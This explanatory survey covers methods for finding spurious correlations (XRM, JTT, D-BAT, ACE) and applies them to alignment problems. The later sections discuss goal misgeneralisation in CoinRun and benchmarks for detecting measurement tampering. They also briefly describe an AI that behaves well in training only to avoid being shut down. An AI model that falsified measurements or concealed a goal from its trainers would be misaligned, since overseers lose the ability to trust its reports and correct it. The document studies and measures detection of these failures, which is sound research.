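On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 61% for ERM. Group DRO reached 87%, whether its groups came from XRM or from human labels. Inferring groups from a single network's errors gave 79% when training stopped at exactly the right moment and 68% otherwise. XRM doesn't require such precise timing, and it selects its settings by counting how many labels it has replaced by the end of training. It also sorts the validation images into groups, so tuning the final learner doesn't require human group labels either.

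The fuller results vary somewhat between two versions of the paper. In one, Group DRO scores 88.1% with XRM's groups and 86.5% with human groups. In the other, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) report 86.1% and 88.0%. In both, the inferred groups are about as good as the human ones on this dataset. In the text, JTT is the next best method without group labels, at an average of 58.9% over four datasets, but the accompanying table lists BAM, which also amplifies the first model's bias, at 79.8%. XRM averages 80.4% in one version and 79.4% in the other, so its lead over BAM is not established.

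A test on four versions of Colored MNIST shows what XRM assumes. In two of them the digit's shape is the core feature, and in the other two its colour is:

| How often shape and colour match the training label | Core feature | ERM | XRM with Group DRO | Using the core feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% and 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| 85% and 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
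| 85% and 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have the same pooled training data, and so do the last two, so no procedure that uses only these data can determine whether to prefer ERM or XRM. XRM assumes that the feature that networks learn fastest is the wrong one, and a user has to judge from knowledge of the task whether this is true.

### Disagreement instead of error

D-BAT trains two models to disagree, but a copy of a network saved early in training already disagrees with the final network on some images. LaBonte and colleagues use these disagreements to choose which held-out examples to label for their last-layer adjustment. They also tried comparing the ERM network with a copy in which some units were switched off at random. Both copies are regularised, meaning they are kept from fitting the data completely. They measure disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence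 between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and sample each label equally often during the adjustment.

The linear classifier of birds and backgrounds from earlier helps explain why this finds exceptions. If we convert its scores to probabilities with the logistic function, its confidence in the right answer between training times 1 and 100 rose 25 points for birds on their usual background, from 74% to 99%, and 39 points for birds on an unusual background, from 52% to 92%. LaBonte and colleagues prove for a linear last layer, under their assumptions, that the two models disagree more on minority examples, whichever model relies more on the spurious feature.

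Methods like JTT lack this last property, because they assume that the early model is the more dependent one. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy *falls* as training goes on. Choosing examples by the fully trained network's errors did badly there:

| Selection of held-out examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
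| Largest disagreement with the early copy | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies, and the two rules are nearly tied except on CivilComments. Selection by error picked out more of the worst groups, so group imbalance cannot explain the poor result. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the largest errors belong to the noisiest or most difficult examples, while disagreement selects uncertain ones. On MultiNLI, the adjusted network's accuracy on the examples selected by error could be as low as 0%, because the features it had already learned were not enough to fit them.

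Some of the gain again comes from balancing the classes rather than from finding exceptions. Refitting the last layer on all the held-out CelebA images gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.9%, and balancing the two hair colours during refitting raised it to 73.7%. On Waterbirds, balanced refitting on the whole held-out set reached 92.6%, so selecting examples could add almost no accuracy, though it would reduce the number of labels needed.

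### When mistakes mislead

If background and bird type are completely correlated in the training data, a background classifier makes no mistakes there that could help a second model learn to use the bird. This is why JTT reached only 26.5% on Waterbirds-CC. EIIL and XRM have the same weakness, since the environment where background and bird conflict would be empty. Selecting held-out examples by disagreement can still work, but only if someone has collected images of birds on unusual backgrounds.

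Any mistakes that remain in such data probably come from wrong labels. The loss that biases LfF's first network was designed for noisy labels. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) explains that this loss makes a network fit the easy, correctly labelled examples first and memorise the mislabelled ones slowly. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, a method that treats confident held-out mistakes as a sign of wrong labels, whereas XRM treats them as a sign of a minority group.

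Even a small amount of label noise can corrupt the inferred groups. Suppose that 2% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, at random. About 70 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird". A background classifier could not distinguish them from the waterbirds on land, of which only 55 would still have the right label. More than half of that group would then be mislabelled landbirds, and a method that gives the group extra weight would teach the second model to call them waterbirds. Labelling the backgrounds by hand would not solve this, because the wrong bird labels would still put these landbirds in the same group.

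The 25% label noise in Colored MNIST does less damage because Arjovsky and colleagues based each digit's colour on the noisy label, which makes shape equally reliable whether or not the colour matches the label. In a collection of bird photographs with some wrong labels, the background is correlated with the actual bird rather than its label. With 2% noise, the bird would predict the label on 99.9% of the images where background and label match and on 72% of the others, so even the core feature would fail the invariance test.

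The remaining difficulty is choosing when to stop the first model. On Waterbirds, JTT worked best when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes. Too little or too much training made its mistakes less informative. Liu and colleagues chose this number, and every other setting, by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. JTT's sharp drop without those labels is not unusual:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without |
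|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| EIIL | 78.7% | 64.5% | 77.8% | 41.7% |

Few such labels are necessary. JTT still reached 86.9% accuracy on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, a tenth of the usual number, but only 76.0% with half as many. Someone has to know what the spurious feature is to label even these images, though, and could also use that knowledge to refit the last layer directly. LaBonte and colleagues also use group labels to choose their settings, and report that 1% of the usual number is enough. XRM has the strongest evidence of the methods here for working without group labels.

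### Identifiable but hard to find

When the environments are correct and the spurious feature behaves differently across them, unlimited data can in principle identify the invariant rule. However, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* constructs a case where finding that rule would take an impractical amount of computation.

Each example in the construction is a long list of numbers $Z$ plus one extra number $W$. The label $Y$ depends on $Z$ only through a weighted sum of a few of its entries, and nobody tells the learner which. The extra number is spurious:

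$$W = \mu_e Y + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu_e$ differs between environments. Two environments are enough. The hidden weighted sum is the only direction that best combines predictive power with stability, so the problem has a unique answer. A search through all the candidates finds it from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the search itself takes exponential time. Any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to the answer would also solve a sparse-recovery problem, the task of finding a few relevant entries in a long list, which the paper assumes to be intractable.

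The result depends heavily on that assumption, which is that some sparse-recovery problem cannot be solved by any polynomial-time algorithm, although its labelled samples are easy to generate without knowing the answer and its candidate answers are easy to score from data. The planted clique problem, in which someone hides a fully connected group in a random network, motivates the assumption, but the paper does not derive the assumption from it. The result also concerns worst cases.

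A simple comparison of correlations across environments would expose the spurious feature in this construction, because its relation to the label changes. The core feature is hard to find, and would be even if $W$ were absent. The theorem is therefore most relevant to tasks where ERM has not learned the core feature at all and a second model would have to discover it from scratch.

In the same paper's experiments with 20 features, four of them invariant, checking all combinations needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. These experiments imitate the difficulty but don't implement the construction in the proof. The paper also lists conditions that make fast recovery possible, for instance when spurious features' correlations with the label vary between environments and core features' correlations don't. It places Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST roughly in this category,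 so computational hardness probably doesn't explain failures on them.

For one linear model, the paper shows that the number of examples needed falls with the square of the difference between environments, so doubling the difference cuts the data needed to a quarter. This favours EIIL and XRM, which look for the largest difference they can find, provided that the difference concerns the spurious feature and not the core one.

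## Tests on alignment problems: CoinRun and measurement tampering

A system that learns to act can make the same kind of mistake as a classifier that relies on the background. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. During training, the reward may fit both the goal its designers intended and a simpler substitute. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

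Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example simple enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices by finding weights for price, stops and night travel that explain them. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and minds stops the most. In the training examples she always chose a direct night flight over flights with a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, although they favour expensive night flights. Suppose the assistant then has to choose between two direct flights:

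| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, price 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Night, price 9 | −12 | 11 |

With the second set of weights, it books the flight Alice likes less.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry about this ambiguity in much more capable systems. Throughout training, an AI with the intended goal could act identically to one that has a different goal but knows that bad behaviour would get it shut down. Even a system intelligent enough to notice the ambiguity might not ask about it, because a system can know what people want without acting on it. In a hypothetical case from Shah, Varma and colleagues, a scheduling assistant trained before the pandemic keeps booking restaurants even though it knows that its user now prefers video calls.

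As one remedy, they suggest keeping all the functions that fit the training data and deferring to a person where these disagree. They warn that a system requiring unanimous agreement may be too cautious to be useful. D-BAT, DivDis and ACE are ways to find at least one alternative function that ordinary training would miss.

### Concept extrapolation and HappyFaces

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, came to these methods through what he calls concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, defines it as safely extending a concept from the narrow setting in which it was defined to a more general one. Its example is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. An AI police officer using that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The old definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness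 and a decaying brain always occurred together, until medicine made it possible for them to occur separately.

In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explained why unlabelled data matter for training classifiers to disagree. In his example, each labelled image shows a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label. The useful split is between top and bottom if the unlabelled images contain zeros above ones, but it is a different split if they contain digits with mismatched left and right halves.

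Armstrong also described an assumption close to the one behind D-BAT. Suppose an AI learns about happiness from videos of happy people. "Produce such videos" fits the training data perfectly, but he believes that "make people happy" is among the next simplest explanations, much simpler than any involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he had not proved this, and that how well concepts extrapolate is more a question for experiments than for theory.

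Aligned AI made a small public test of the problem, called HappyFaces. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". Entrants must produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression, using unlabelled photographs in which the two sometimes conflict. If both classifiers relied on the word, they would score 100% on the word and 50% on the expression on balanced test images, so only an average above 75% indicates progress.

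The main score in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* is the average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%. Aligned AI compared its own methods with DivDis, which works best near 50%. Low mix rates are a reasonable priority, since a deployed system should detect a problem after few conflicting examples, but this range put DivDis at a disadvantage.

Readers of the announcement questioned what the test measured. One argued that it was mainly a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabelled photographs into four groups, match two of them to the labelled "HAPPY" and "SAD" photographs, and assign one of the remaining groups to each label. The two possible assignments would give the two classifiers. This would work only if the groups formed around words and expressions instead of features such as hair or lighting.

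Another reader asked how the organisers would stop entrants from cropping the photographs so that one classifier saw only the face. Cropping would use human knowledge of which features matter, and entrants were meant to solve the test without it. The first reader replied that a customer buying a safety system would want such knowledge built in. Aligned AI answered that it meant the method to be added to systems that expert engineers had already built, to help those systems when features that were correlated in training stopped being correlated in use.

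The company also recreated an old story about a tank detector that learned to recognise sunny weather. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman fine-tuned a CLIP image model on photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones, and the model learned to classify by brightness. Their algorithm used less biased, unlabelled photographs to produce another classifier that recognised tanks. The two photographs on which the classifiers differed most were enough to distinguish the classifiers. The demonstration includes sample images but no accuracy figures, and when a reader asked how the algorithm worked, the reply referred to a forthcoming paper.

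### CoinRun: the coin or the end of the level?

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the far right during training, so getting the coin and going to the right earned the same reward on every level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

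Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated this with an agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, then applied ACE:

1. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. It received no rewards there.
2. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.
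3. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels and compared them with a simple program that moved or jumped to the right at random:

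| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin | Gain over random rightward movement |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward movement | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, which is true of the gains in the right-hand column. The share of levels in which the agent did not get the coin fell from 41% to 28%. The paper does not separate the remaining failures into deaths and missed coins.

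The agents' behaviour supports the claim that ACE changed the goal. In one game level, the standard agent jumped over the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. These are selected examples, however. A stronger test would be to make the coin invisible, which leaves an agent's other skills intact. Shah, Varma and colleagues did this with their own standard agent and found that its rewards hardly changed, so it had been hitting the coin by accident.

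Averaging the candidates works in CoinRun because an agent can pursue both goals in one level, but it can fail when the goals conflict. Averaging the two sets of weights in the flight example gives 0 for price, −5 for stops and −0.5 for night travel. An assistant with those weights would avoid stops but pay any price for a daytime flight.

### How much extra information did the agent have?

The paper emphasises that ACE used no new reward information from the test levels, but the agent had other help. It first saw coins away from the right-hand wall in the 50 unlabelled levels. The human choice supplied one bit of information about the intended goal, although the prudent agent did not use it. The extra training also gave the agent practice on the kind of levels used for testing.

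That practice was only 0.05% as long as the original training, but the standard agent had none. The paper doesn't include a standard agent that trains for the same 100,000 steps on the new levels with "go to the right" as its reward, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with the levels. With 50,000 test levels, random variation in which levels were chosen accounts for only a few tenths of a percentage point. Differences between training runs could matter more, but the paper gives only one success rate per agent.

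A developer who can supply rewards in varied levels has a simpler solution. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent with coins in the last 20% of each level, and it learned to find coins anywhere. ACE is useful when developers cannot provide such rewards, or when they did not think to vary the coin's position before deploying the agent. Armstrong and colleagues call ACE proprietary and do not describe how it formed the two candidates, so other researchers could not reproduce the experiment from the paper.

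The paper suggests that ACE could solve many other cases of goal misgeneralisation and might scale to a full solution. CoinRun is an unusually favourable case because it has two candidate goals that a person can tell apart in a pair of images. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, which was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour.

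Another of their games shows a failure that a second candidate reward would not address. The agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained on levels where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests. Picking up a key earned nothing, so the rewards already ruled out "collect keys" and identified the right goal, but the agent still learned a habit that suited only the training levels.

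### Detecting falsified measurements

Developers often have to judge an AI system's work by indirect measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. Measurement tampering occurs when the system interferes with several measurements so that a bad outcome looks good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for training and testing detectors. Each has trusted examples, where all the measurements are correct, and untrusted examples, where some may be false and the detector is not given labels showing which.

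The task resembles one with a complete spurious correlation. The core feature is whether the outcome is actually good, and the spurious feature is whether every measurement is positive. The two features agree on the trusted examples and conflict on "fake positives", where every measurement is positive but the outcome is bad.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two of the four datasets:

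| | Diamond in a Vault | Generated Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Short Python programs | Stories about an AI with a profit target |
| Intended question | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Will the company's account really contain the money? |
| Measurements | Three printed properties of the vault | Three audit checks |
| Training examples in the benchmark | 25,000 | 3,825 |
| Fake positives among untrusted examples | 10% | About 15% |
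| Language model for the ACE test | CodeGen-350M | Pythia-1B |

The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied both the audit results and the "true" answers, so the second dataset measures agreement with GPT-4's judgement. Daniels and colleagues trained two small models, with 350 million and about one billion parameters.

The score is the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the chest X-ray test. Here it measures how well a method ranks real positives above fake ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Daniels and colleagues averaged it over eight training runs with different random seeds. They compared ACE and DivDis with two simple baselines, one trained only on the trusted examples and one that used the predicted measurements as its score.

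They also included the strongest earlier method, probing for evidence of tampering. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal representation as input. This one learns to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other, on the theory that contradictions often result from failed attempts at tampering.

The probe remained the best detector on both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds and beat the baselines by a wide margin on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but scored below ACE, especially on the stories. The probe scored higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 that Roger and colleagues reported for it. Daniels and colleagues suspect this is because of small differences in how they trained the underlying model, and they advise against comparing scores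 across the two papers.

ACE had two advantages on this task. Its bound of 0.1 was close to the true share of fake positives, which a user would not normally know. Also, an outcome that is actually good almost always produces positive measurements, so when the heads disagree, the intended classifier must be the one that answers "bad outcome". Nobody has to label examples to choose between them.

Daniels and colleagues emphasise that ACE ignores the measurements on untrusted examples, while the probe depends on them. This is true of ACE's loss. But they also say that detectors in this benchmark must use a model already trained to predict measurements, including untrusted ones. If ACE's heads started from that model, the untrusted measurements may still have shaped the features available to the heads.

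ACE does not rely on contradictory measurements, which would matter most if an AI system never left traces of failed tampering. The diamonds and stories datasets do contain such traces. According to Roger and colleagues, their other two datasets lack strong evidence of this kind. In one of these, the task is to determine whether a program that passes its tests is actually correct, which is the closest of the four tasks to a problem developers face now. ACE has no reported results on either dataset. In the 2023 experiments, no method beat the baselines on program correctness, but the probe beat them on the other dataset.

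The untrusted examples are also harder and more varied than the trusted ones. The trusted stories, for instance, use simple language. ACE's heads could therefore disagree about whatever looks unfamiliar, as they could with sharper photographs. The AUROC partly controls for this because it compares real and fake positives that both come from the untrusted set, but the fake positives may still look stranger than the real ones. Roger and colleagues trained a detector only to separate trusted from untrusted positives, and it beat the baselines on both datasets. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show that ACE's second head learned whether the diamond was safe.

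The diamond benchmark also makes the ranking easier because its validation set leaves out cases where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive anyway. Real use would include these cases. A user would also need a threshold for raising an alarm, which the AUROC does not provide.

A critic commenting on *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* doubts that developers can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. This objection applies more to the probe than to ACE, which needs only one overall measurement. But both need trusted examples whose measurements are known to be right.

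### Reward models and larger language models

Few studies appear to have applied these methods directly to current language models. Daniels and colleagues call their tampering test an early application and suggest monitoring untrusted models while they are in use as a possible next step. Two papers from 2026 use disagreement among models that judge AI answers, but their goal is to find informative examples.

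*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) studies preference models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. It trains two answer-writing models to produce pairs of answers on which an ensemble of preference models disagrees. Training raised the average variance of the ensemble's predictions on new prompts from 0.0051 to 0.0139. After training, 33.7% of pairs exceeded a variance threshold that 10% had exceeded before. Unlike D-BAT, which trains a second model to disagree on given examples, this method searches for examples on which existing models disagree. As with DivDis's heads, disagreement does not expose mistakes that all the models share, such as rewarding a confident tone.

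*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a protocol for choosing training prompts. Several judges score at least two answers to each prompt. After the scores are put on a common scale, training concentrates on the prompts where the judges disagree most. The paper warns that these prompts may simply produce longer answers, so it includes a comparison set with similar initial scores, chosen without regard to disagreement, to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of training on hard examples.
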